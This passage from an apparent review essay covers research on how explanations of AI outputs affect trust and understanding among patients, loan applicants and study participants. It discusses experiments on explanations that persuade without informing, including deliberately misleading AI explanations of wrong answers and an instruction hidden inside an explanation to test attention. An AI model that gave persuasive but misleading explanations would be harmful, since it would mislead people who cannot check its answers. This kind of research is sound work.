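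When the doctor saw everything together, trust was 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it only highlighted (4.87 versus 5.51). When the doctor judged first, the difference was 0.19 points (5.35 versus 5.54), too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between these two differences is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Willingness to follow the advice showed a similar but less certain pattern (p = 0.07), and in the first experiment it did not clearly differ between any of the groups. The diagnosis was always worrying, and people may follow such advice to be safe, even when they doubt how the doctor reached it.

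Many participants feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. This concern is reasonable, because the Italian clinicians in the COVID-19 study accepted many wrong predictions. Schaffernak and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own judgement first. But participants never learned whether the AI was right or whether it agreed with the doctor, so their ratings show only which descriptions reassure people. A clinic could use the reassuring description even if its doctors did not look at the images first.

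The experiments give a hint about how well people understand what an AI did, although they were not designed to measure this. After reading all four stories, participants had to say what the AI had done. In the first experiment, 95 of 625 respondents (15%) answered incorrectly. In the second, 189 of 850 (22%) were wrong about either the AI's role or its timing. Participants could not look back at the text, and the researchers had deliberately kept the differences subtle. The main results exclude the people who answered incorrectly, although including them changed little. Still, a sizeable minority did not remember who had done what, minutes after reading about it four times. A patient who is told only once, along with bad news about their eyesight, may well do worse.

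The participants averaged about 25 years old and were mostly women, and many combined a job with part-time study. Older patients, who are more likely to have some of the eye diseases in the stories, might react differently.

### Distrust and misunderstanding

In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) compared AI with an older tool, the risk calculator, which applies simple arithmetic to facts such as age and smoking. They surveyed 1,185 American adults in mid-2024 about six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. Each participant considered two recommendations from a doctor alone, two from a doctor using a risk calculator, and two from a doctor using AI.

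The results are odds ratios. Suppose 80% of people trust the recommendation of a doctor with a calculator, so the odds are 80/20 = 4. The odds ratio for a doctor with AI was 0.59, so the odds would be 4 × 0.59 = 2.36, and about 70% would trust the recommendation. For a doctor alone, the ratio was 1.35, so about 84% would trust it. People's intentions to follow the advice differed much less. If 80% intended to follow the advice of a doctor with a calculator, about 77% would intend to follow that of a doctor with AI.

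When participants chose directly between the three, they most often picked the doctor with a calculator, although they had trusted a doctor alone more. A hospital surveying patients would therefore get a different answer depending on whether it asked whom they trusted or whom they would choose. The medical decision also strongly affected whether participants intended to follow the advice, with odds about three-quarters lower for the heart failure case than for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

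The survey itself may have caused some of the distrust. Before the questions, participants read that calculators' predictions can easily be explained and that AI predictions cannot always be. This is often true, but reading it first could make people wary of AI.

Rossi and colleagues also took participants' comments to suggest that some people misunderstood AI's ability to tailor a prediction to one patient. Participants in the German experiments similarly doubted that an AI could take account of what makes a patient unique. Whether a particular tool does so is a question of fact, and a doctor can tell a patient which details about them the model did and did not receive. The patient might trust the model more on learning that it used their medical history, or less on learning that it received only a single image. Either way, the patient would have a better reason for their opinion, but a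 study that measures only trust would count the first conversation as a success and the second as a failure.

### Which facts move patients

A label on a medical device has room for only a few facts. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues tested which ones influence patients. They showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. In one experiment, participants saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each fact added to the probability that people chose a device.

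| Fact on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval (stated or not mentioned) | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Performance (high or low) | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Oversight by the patient's healthcare provider (stated or not mentioned) | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care (stated or not mentioned) | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing (only with consent, or unless the patient objects) | +9.0 | +10.9 |
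| Expert endorsement (stated or not mentioned) | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| Validation (external or internal) | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Safety checks (proactive or reactive) | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Patients gave most weight to facts that are easy to interpret, such as approval and a provider's oversight. They can't examine the device themselves, but they can take these facts as signs that someone competent has. External validation hardly mattered to them, although it is some of the best evidence that a device will work for people unlike those in its training data. This finding could be used as a reason to leave external validation off the label to increase sales, or to explain it better so that patients understand the device.

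The performance and approval effects in the table are based on different kinds of comparison. People compared labels reporting good performance with labels reporting bad performance, but they compared labels reporting approval with labels that did not mention it. The experiment therefore does not show how they would react to a label that said "not approved".

In a second experiment, participants rated labels one at a time. They described 84% of the labels as easy to understand, and none of the eight facts significantly changed these ratings, but several made participants more willing to trust and use the device. Nobody tested whether participants had understood the labels correctly.

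A researcher could easily test whether participants understood the label by asking how likely someone is to have the condition after an alert. The label's performance section gave the app's accuracy separately for people with and without the condition. Suppose both figures are 95% and 20 of every 1,000 users have the condition. The app will correctly alert 19 of those 20, but will also alert 5% of the other 980, or 49 people. The right answer is therefore 19 out of 68, or 28%, but many participants who found the label easy to read might answer 95%.

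The choices suggest that patients' understanding varied. High performance made those with strong health literacy 21 percentage points more likely to choose a device for their own care, but it made those with weak health literacy only 8 points more likely. Nearly everyone should prefer a device that works better, so some of the second group may not have understood the figures. They may also have cared more about other things, but Zhu and colleagues did not ask.

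Patients can also ask a chatbot to explain what a doctor has told them. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who use AI for health questions, some of whom used it to understand a diagnosis. In a survey of 546 others, those who felt that AI helped them understand their diagnoses also tended to trust doctors more. The survey cannot establish which came first, and Ding and Wang did not check whether people's understanding matched what the doctor had meant.

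### What the law entitles people to hear

In the European Union, a refused loan applicant has some right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the credit agency had made the assessment.

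The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

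The ruling therefore calls for an explanation that is faithful as well as easy to follow. For the loan applicant, this suggests a counterfactual explanation, such as the level of card use at which the bank would have approved the loan. Unlike the attributions, this explanation would differ between the linear model and the model with a threshold.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human makes the final choice. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.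 Neither this right nor the earlier one requires the organisation to check that the person understood the answer.

The AI Act's general start date, which applied to Article 86, was 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the postponed rules' definition of a high-risk system, so people may not be able to use it effectively before then.

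Article 86 would not help many of the patients in these experiments, even after that date. It covers a specific list of uses, and AI that helps a doctor read eye images would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list. Schaffernak and colleagues write that there is no established or regulated standard for how doctors should tell patients about the AI they use, which leaves the wording to each clinic.

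## What a conversation with an explainer adds

A label on a device gives every patient the same words, and a patient who misreads them may never find out. In a conversation, people can ask about whatever is unclear, and the explainer can tell from their questions what they have misunderstood. Many researchers have recommended explaining AI through conversation, but few have measured whether people understand more afterwards.

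### Fifteen minutes with a hidden expert

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested this with 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore, who had to pick the best of three image classifiers (models that name the object in a picture). On a standard set of images, the three classifiers were right 84%, 72% and 57% of the time. But they all gave the same answers for the five images in the test, so participants could compare only the explanations for those answers. Some participants saw explanations from LIME, which outlined the most important regions of the image, and others saw heat maps from Grad-CAM. In one example, all three classifiers recognised a Siamese cat, and the right choice was the one whose explanation highlighted the cat's head and body but not the background.

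After a first attempt at the test, half of the participants discussed another example in a text chat with a human expert, who they believed was an AI system. The other half reread the material on their own for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then took the same test again.

The net gain in the table is the change among people who talked to the expert minus the change among people who reread the material.

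| | Talked to the expert | Reread the material | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right classifier chosen, LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% | 12 points |
| Right classifier chosen, Grad-CAM | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% | 12 points |
| Own rating of understanding (1–7), LIME | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.57 → 4.60 | 1.24 |
| Own rating of understanding (1–7), Grad-CAM | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.07 → 4.40 | 0.93 |
| Trust in the explanation method (1–7), LIME | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 | 0.78 |
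| Trust in the explanation method (1–7), Grad-CAM | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 | 0.59 |

A conversation therefore helped people understand, and the difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). But a difference of 12 percentage points is only 0.6 of a question on a five-question test. People who saw LIME's explanations began barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and they still chose wrongly almost half the time after talking to an expert.

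Participants' ratings of their own understanding don't reflect this or show which group was doing badly. After the conversation, the two groups gave similar ratings, 5.3 for LIME and 5.4 for Grad-CAM, but the LIME group chose correctly 53% of the time and the Grad-CAM group 92%. The Grad-CAM questions may have been easier, though, and people can understand an explanation without being able to choose between models.

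### What people asked

The conversations averaged about 27 messages of 14 words each, or roughly 400 words. Participants asked 397 questions. About two-thirds concerned basic ideas in machine learning, or what explanation methods are and how they work. Only 16 were about reading the diagrams, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the diagrams were fairly easy to understand.

The conversations give reason to doubt this. Several participants thought a heat map showed real heat coming from the animals and wondered how the model had measured it. One asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" People who think they know what the colours mean have no reason to ask, so a small number of questions is weak evidence that a diagram is clear.

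Other participants thought the explanation method was part of the classifier and helped it recognise the image. One, who had no background in the field, raised the problem of faithfulness by asking how anyone could be sure that the classifier and a separately trained explanation model followed the same logic.

The researchers often could not have predicted what people would ask. This is a strong argument for conversation, because a written explanation can only address misunderstandings its author has thought of. However, once 60 people have asked their questions, an author can write down the answers for everyone else.

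### Was it the conversation that helped?

The experiment cannot show whether people learned from the conversation itself or only from the information in it, because those who reread the material received no new information. A better comparison would have given them a written lesson or the transcript of someone else's conversation. If they had also gained 12 points, the bank could print a good leaflet instead of training its staff to hold conversations.

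Written text can change how people feel about an explanation, even without a conversation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, gave 128 people charts with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and of their trust by 0.26. The researchers did not test what people actually understood.

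Zhang and colleagues picked images for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible explanation, to test whether people could use an explanation that contained useful information. A participant could therefore do well by choosing the explanation closest to their own idea of how to recognise a cat. This strategy would fail whenever a poor model came with a sensible explanation.

For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the extra trust was justified. The examples that people discussed with the expert were also reasonable. To test whether the conversations made people better judges, the researchers would have needed to include some misleading explanations and check whether trust in them fell. They acknowledge that they did not examine misplaced trust.

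Finally, participants thought they were talking to a machine, which makes it less likely that they were simply deferring to a human expert. But a refused loan applicant would usually know that the bank's representative is a person, and might take the answers more seriously or be too embarrassed to ask what a model is.

### Leaky explanations

People need an explainer most when the answer to their question isn't in the explanation they have. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, call an explanation "leaky" if it leaves out details that the recipient needs to interpret it correctly. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question. The refused applicant's attributions show which variable lowered the score most, but not whether using the card less would help, because the chart leaves out whether the model is linear.

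To find out what people do in this situation, the researchers interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They showed them a model that scores requests for a higher card limit, and an applicant called Alex with a score of 31. Each participant saw three explanations, one at a time:

- attributions from SHAP
- a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest changes that would raise the score enough
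- response curves, which showed how Alex's score would change if one variable changed and the others stayed the same.

After each explanation, participants answered four questions using only what it showed. No single explanation contained all four answers. The table shows how many of the nine participants worked out an answer that the explanation did not support.

| Question | Attributions | Counterfactual | Response curves |
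|---|---|---|---|
| Which variables had the biggest impact? | Answer available | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value raise or lower the score? | Answer available | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Answer available |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Answer available | Answer available |

Participants mostly understood what an explanation showed. When the explanation didn't contain the answer they needed, they rarely noticed and instead made up a rule for working it out. One participant reasoned that three variables with negative contributions must have had low values, so Alex should increase them. By the same rule, the refused loan applicant should use their card *more*, even though using it too much had lowered their score.

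With the response curves, all nine people judged a variable's importance by the size or shape of its curve. A steep curve shows that the score would change if the variable did, but the variable's current value may have had little effect. In the linear loan model, for example, card use contributes zero for someone with average use, even though any change in it would move their score.

Participants also combined the effects shown in several curves to work out what Alex should change. The researchers did not treat this as a mistake, but it is reliable only if each variable's effect does not depend on the others.

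### Why more explanations did not help

To give people the explanation they were missing, Xuan and colleagues showed the same nine people all three explanations on one screen. Together, these contained every answer, but participants often picked a favourite and used it for everything. One had ranked the variables from the response curves, found that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could be used for ranking. Data scientists had made a similar mistake when they checked a chart against the corrupted data behind it. Another participant found the attributions confusing and ignored them.

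The researchers then let participants question a chatbot, which replied with whichever explanation suited the question. One participant had assumed that the variables in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones, and still believed this after reading the attributions, which do show importance. The chatbot had given the right explanation but had not said why the counterfactual one could not answer the question.

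These results come from only nine people, who saw the dashboard and the chatbot after they had committed to answers. Someone who saw all three explanations from the start might have used them better. But the interviews show how a correct answer can leave a misunderstanding uncorrected.

### How much it helps to state the limits

The team's improved chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, first works out what the user wants to know. It then checks this against the researchers' notes on what each explanation shows, how the tool produces it and what users can't conclude from it. If the user asks something that an explanation can't answer, the chatbot says why and then shows one that can. For example, it might say that a response curve shows what happens when one variable changes, but doesn't measure how much that variable contributed to the current score, and then show the attributions.

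In an online study, 316 people saw either attributions or response curves. About a third saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third also used a version of the chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but did not offer a second explanation, and the rest used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot, so the test measured what they had learned. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

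| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions recognised, attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable questions correct, attributions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Stating the limits added 21 percentage points for attributions and 18 for response curves. The second explanation added another 16 points for attributions and 26 for response curves. Even with the full Navigator, people still gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

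A person who answered "cannot tell" every time would recognise all the unanswerable questions, so a warning might appear to work just by making people more cautious. The last row of the table argues against this, because people who used the chatbots also did better on questions that did have an answer. With response curves, the full Navigator raised the score on those questions by 13.4 points. (The paper also gives overall scores, but two of the three for attributions do not match these separate figures.)

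No group in the online study received a second explanation without the statement of limits, because this approach had failed in the interviews. The study therefore cannot show how much of the Navigator's success came from the second explanation alone and how much came from combining it with the statement of limits.

It also had no group that just read the limits beside the chart. Xuan and colleagues argue that a full list of limits would overload people, which may be true, but one sentence about the most common mistake would be easy to add. In the study by Truss and colleagues, for example, the text beside a heat map of a faulty circuit board said that the map showed where the problem was, not why it had occurred.

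The results probably overstate the Navigator's effect in ordinary use. Its notes included the misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered much the same things. Participants also had to ask at least ten questions before they could continue, and they averaged about 12. A bank customer who is satisfied with a wrong interpretation might not ask any questions.

People's opinions were again a poor guide to how well they understood. People who saw attributions with the limits stated understood them better than those who saw the attributions alone, but rated them as less detailed.

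### Chatbots in place of the expert

Three of the researchers behind the hidden-expert experiment later helped build a chatbot for the same job. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that processes images and text. They had it generate practice conversations about explanations, removed replies that a separate detector flagged as false, and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this five times.

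The researchers then gave 60 people the same kind of test as before, with LIME, Grad-CAM and two other explanation methods. One group of 20 talked to the trained chatbot, another to the original LLaVA-1.5, and the third read the material without a chatbot. Each person answered five questions before the session and five after it, so each group gave 100 answers each time.

| | Right answers before | Right answers after | Change in own rating of understanding | Change in trust |
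|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read alone | 45 | 47 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Original chatbot | 46 | 54 | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| Trained chatbot | 46 | 67 | +1.30 | +0.88 |

The original chatbot improved people's sense of understanding much more than their actual understanding. Compared with reading alone, it produced nearly two-thirds of the trained chatbot's gain in self-rated understanding but only about a third of its gain in correct answers. These proportions are rough because each group had 20 people.

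Three annotators also checked a sample of 30 replies from each chatbot and judged about 83% of the trained chatbot's replies to be factually correct, compared with 72% for the original. A user who asked the trained chatbot six questions could expect about one wrong answer, and would probably not know which. Some errors would be especially harmful to someone with a leaky explanation. In one of its practice conversations, the model was asked about the limitations of Grad-CAM and replied, "No, there are no limitations to the method." The detector caught that reply, but was only about 80% accurate in tests.

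None of these studies directly compares a human explainer with a machine. The closest comparison is between the two experiments by Zhang and colleagues. After talking to the trained chatbot, people chose correctly 52% of the time with LIME and 92% with Grad-CAM, nearly the same as after talking to the hidden expert (53% and 92%). But each of the chatbot's figures comes from only five people, so a single answer changes it by four percentage points, and the two experiments recruited different participants. The results suggest that a machine may be able to match the expert on this narrow test, but they cannot establish which is better. Newer models would probably make fewer factual errors than LLaVA-1.5.

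A more fluent chatbot does not necessarily explain better. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had 306 people decide on ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw no explanations. Others could use five explanation tools through a dashboard, one of two chatbots with fixed menus, or a GPT-4 chatbot that accepted any question.

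The paper's abstract claims that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the paper's objective test of understanding did not support this. The test compared the three variables each person considered most important with SHAP's ranking for the AI. The GPT-4 group did worse on this test than people who used the dashboard or the menus. The test is imperfect because participants named the variables behind their own decisions, and someone who understood the AI perfectly might still disagree with it.

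The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, but its decisions were no more accurate. When the AI gave wrong advice, people who had first decided correctly kept to their decision 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and only 11% with GPT-4.

The results may differ from those of the image experiments because the explainers had different roles. The hidden expert and the trained chatbot helped people learn what an explanation meant, and people then had to use that knowledge on their own. The GPT-4 chatbot mainly gave people more explanations of the advice in front of them, much like the chatbot that failed to correct misunderstandings in the interviews.

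### Explanation as joint work

The recipient also affects how well a conversation goes. In 2021, Rohlfing and colleagues proposed that explainer and recipient build an explanation together. The explainer adjusts to signs of confusion, and the recipient helps decide what needs explaining by asking questions. On this view, even a knowledgeable explainer can fail if the recipient asks nothing or asks about the wrong thing.

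Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, filmed this process in 29 sessions with 77 people. One side of the screen showed a simulation in which cartoon cats learned to dodge falling hot dogs, with sliders that changed how the cats learned. The other side had a GPT-4 chatbot that could refer to the simulation's code. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes to work out how the system behaved.

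In one session, a married couple treated the simulation as a contest and asked the chatbot who it wanted to win. It replied that it had no preferences, and that the purpose was to watch how AI-controlled cats improved. The wife read part of the reply aloud and concluded that the AI "plays for cats". The chatbot had corrected the assumption that it wanted one side to win, but she used only the part of its reply that fitted that assumption.

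Another pair thought the reset button locked in the slider settings, when it actually restored the defaults and restarted the simulation. They developed a routine of pressing the button and quickly moving the sliders back to compare results. In several other sessions, people thought they were training the cats by moving the mouse or pressing the arrow keys. Asking the chatbot one question might have corrected any of these mistakes, but the chatbot never started a conversation itself.

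Klowait and colleagues did not measure how much anyone understood, and they analyse only three excerpts in detail, so the study cannot show how common such mistakes are. They also argue that the designers' knowledge of the system should not take priority over the understanding people form while using it. That rule is useful for studying how people make sense of a machine, but it would not help a loan applicant, who will be refused again if their understanding is wrong.

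The third excerpt shows how an explainer can help by asking questions. Two men read the chatbot's explanation of mutation, the random changes between one generation of cats and the next. The chatbot ended by asking whether they understood the role of mutation. They laughed, admitted to each other that they only partly did, and asked for more detail. They might have moved on if the chatbot hadn't asked.

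A bank's representative could do the same by asking the refused applicant what they plan to do next. If the applicant says they will cut their card use to 60%, the representative can run the model with that figure and tell them whether the plan would work before they spend months paying down the card.

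## When an explanation persuades without informing

A bank representative can check whether an applicant has understood a refusal by running the model again. Most people who receive an explanation can't test their understanding this way, so they judge the explanation by whether it makes sense to them. This is unreliable if the explainer made or chose the explanation *because* it makes sense, since an explanation of a wrong output can then seem as good as an explanation of a right one.

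An explanation that informs people helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. A simple measure of this is

discernment = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

Suppose that, without an explanation, people accept 80% of a model's correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. Their discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 40 points. If an explanation raises the rates to 90% and 50%, it has persuaded people without informing them, because their discernment is still 40 points. If the rates instead change to 90% and 20%, discernment rises to 70 points and the explanation has informed them.

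Explanations can become persuasive for several reasons. Someone who has to explain why an answer is right looks for evidence in its favour and tends to leave out the rest. Developers also train language models partly on people's preferences between answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that people favour longer, more detailed explanations and that this preference probably shapes what the models write. People can like a detailed explanation even when the answer is wrong.

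### Highlights that support a wrong answer

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared explanations made by people with explanations made by machines, using questions that can be answered from a short passage. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the passage, his son took the title Khagan and extended it to him posthumously. The language model BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty". An attribution method highlighted the words that contributed most to this answer, including "posthumously declared". The passage does say that he was posthumously declared founder of the dynasty, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will find good evidence for a wrong answer.

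The researchers first asked 40 people to answer such questions and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words. Most of the written explanations (60 of 82) just copied or paraphrased the passage. Nine supported a wrong answer that came from misreading the passage.

Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Everyone could read the whole passage and believed that an AI had produced both the answers and the explanations. The explanation always supported the answer, even when the answer was wrong. ChatGPT, for example, was instructed to explain why each answer was correct. The highlights and the written explanations came with different questions, so each set had its own comparison group without explanations.

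| Shown with the answer | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| **First set of questions** | |
| No highlights | 79.2% |
| Highlights by people | 71.9% |
| Machine highlights (integrated gradients) | 80.8% |
| Machine highlights (conservative LRP) | 72.5% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| **Second set of questions** | |
| No explanation | 72.5% |
| Explanation by people | 76.7% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
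| Supporting text from the passage | 67.5% |

The two groups without explanations did better than five of the seven groups with them. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, and chance could easily account for the differences (p = 0.28 for the first set and 0.33 for the second). The study gives no sign that explanations helped people do the task, but it doesn't show that they made people worse at it either.

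Participants' opinions differed more clearly. On a five-point scale, they rated human-made highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those made with integrated gradients, an attribution method. Yet the integrated-gradients group had the highest score in the table. This group also spent longer on each question, and Pafla and colleagues suspect that the less helpful highlights made them check the answers more carefully.

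People who trusted the AI more tended to judge fewer answers correctly (correlation −0.38). The same was true of people who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25) or found them more helpful (−0.26). These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show that trust caused the mistakes. Someone who reads the passage carelessly may miss an error and trust the AI more as a result.

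Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge highlights by comparing them with the words they would have highlighted, and say they did this themselves when they tried out the machine highlights. A person who has misread the passage in the same way as the AI will therefore find that it highlighted the words they expected.

### Why the AI's accuracy matters

Across all nine groups, participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48%). Their scores therefore depended mostly on how they handled the wrong answers, where extra trust could only lower a score. Half of the answers were wrong by design, which is far more than most people would tolerate in a product they use every day.

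As in the study of DeepSeek-R1's exam answers, the effect on people's accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of answers that are right, an explanation changes people's accuracy by

p × (rise in right answers accepted) − (1 − p) × (rise in wrong answers accepted)

Suppose an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 15. If half of the answers are right, accuracy changes by 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 15 = −5 points. If 90% are right, it changes by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = +3 points. In both cases, the explanation reduces discernment, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, by 10 points.

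Participants' ratings had some value, since they rated explanations of right answers as more helpful and higher in quality. But they had the passage in front of them, so they may have worked out that an answer was wrong and then marked down its explanation. People who cannot check the answer would have to judge it by the quality of its explanation.

### Earlier and later evidence

According to Pafla and colleagues' summary of *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's predictions whether or not the predictions were correct. Experts wrote some of the explanations, so the effect is not limited to poor machine-made ones.

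Kim and colleagues found the same effect with language models in a preregistered experiment. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with answers they had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity but attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People who saw an explanation were also more confident in their own final answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake.

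It is harder to establish whether explanations help on balance. According to Pafla and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and no significant benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. Truss and colleagues, who studied written explanations of charts, cite a meta-analysis as evidence that explanations improve performance. Both statements could be true if one is based on comparing explained advice with unexplained advice and the other on comparing explained advice with no advice.

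Pafla and colleagues mention effects as small as 0.07 standard deviations. A simple experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Most individual experiments are far too small, so a finding of "no significant difference" is little help in judging whether explanations help slightly, harm slightly or do nothing.

An explanation might also influence people who barely read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the final choice. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation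 did not follow the instruction.

Spillner and colleagues concede that this was a poor test of attention, because it came with the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the same option as the AI. People generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. With the AI's help, they improved from 65.5% of predictions correct to 72.3%. But the AI was right 73% of the time, so they could have done slightly better by copying it without reading any explanations.

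### Explanations meant to mislead

In all these experiments, the explanations of wrong answers were honest mistakes or routine machine output. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested deliberately misleading explanations on 205 people, who each saw 40 exam-style questions. The AI answered 30 of them wrongly, with a misleading explanation, and the other ten correctly, with an ordinary one. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

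The paper claims that people reported "nearly identical trust" in the two kinds of explanation, with averages of 4.53 for misleading ones and 4.59 for ordinary ones. But these averages cover only about 65% of ratings, those that people said they had based on the explanation. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Participants chose a reason for each rating separately, so the first comparison probably leaves out many cases in which someone knew the answer. Over all ratings, the averages work out at 4.43 and 4.81, a real but small difference on a seven-point scale.

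The table shows trust by how familiar participants said they were with AI.

| Familiarity with AI | Wrong answer, misleading explanation | Right answer, ordinary explanation | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.68 | 4.60 | 38 |
| Slight | 4.31 | 4.97 | 609 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 4.79 | 3,822 |
| Very | 4.46 | 4.81 | 2,883 |
| Expert | 4.17 | 4.59 | 187 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that people with little experience of AI are especially vulnerable. The table does not support this well. Each person had 40 questions, so the 38 ratings in the first row could all come from one participant, and the 187 in the last row from about five. In neither group did ratings of right and wrong answers differ by a statistically significant amount. Among the three larger groups, those only slightly familiar with AI distinguished best between right and wrong answers, with a gap of 0.66 points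 compared with 0.35 for the other two. Familiarity with AI also doesn't mean that someone knows the answer to a question about medicine or law.

The difficulty of the question mattered much more. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (4.73 compared with 4.53). They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and biology (5.10 compared with 4.76) and in business, but trusted them much less than right answers in mathematics, history and law. The most likely reason is that people lowered their trust when they could find the mistake themselves. Patients and customers often need an explanation because they cannot spot mistakes on their own.

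Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, but participants' trust fell only slightly, by an estimated 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session.

The experiment cannot show how much of this trust came from the misleading explanations, because participants never saw a wrong answer with an ordinary explanation or with none. They might have trusted many of the wrong answers anyway. They also rated their trust without having to act on it, and people might check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them.

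### When a study measures only opinions

Researchers can tell that an explanation persuades without informing only if they know which answers are right and which are wrong. A study that measures only whether people say they understand and trust a model will count persuasion as success. The experiment by Truss and colleagues shows how this can happen, since written explanations of charts raised perceived understanding and trust.

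Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works", and their ratings rose for all seven charts in the study. The statistical analysis attributed almost all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) to this increase in perceived understanding. However, the researchers never tested whether participants understood the model, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have created an "illusion" of understanding. Such an illusion could have produced the same ratings, so the results don't establish that people trusted the predictions more because they understood the model.

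The texts also did more than explain the charts. The researchers told the language model to end by describing how the chart helps real users, and to mention improvements in accuracy if the information was available. The text for a circuit-board inspection tool said that heat maps had made inspectors more accurate. That is useful to know and could justifiably raise someone's trust in the tool, but it doesn't help them read the heat map.

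People spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance. The circuit-board text is nearly 200 words long, so some people may have skimmed it. Others may have saved time because they no longer had to work out the chart without help.

The researchers could have settled much of this by asking participants a few questions with right answers, such as whether the circuit-board heat map identifies the kind of defect (it does not), and comparing the answers of people who had and had not read the text. They themselves recommend comprehension checks and tests of error detection before anyone uses such explanations for high-stakes decisions.

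### Explanations that make checking cheap

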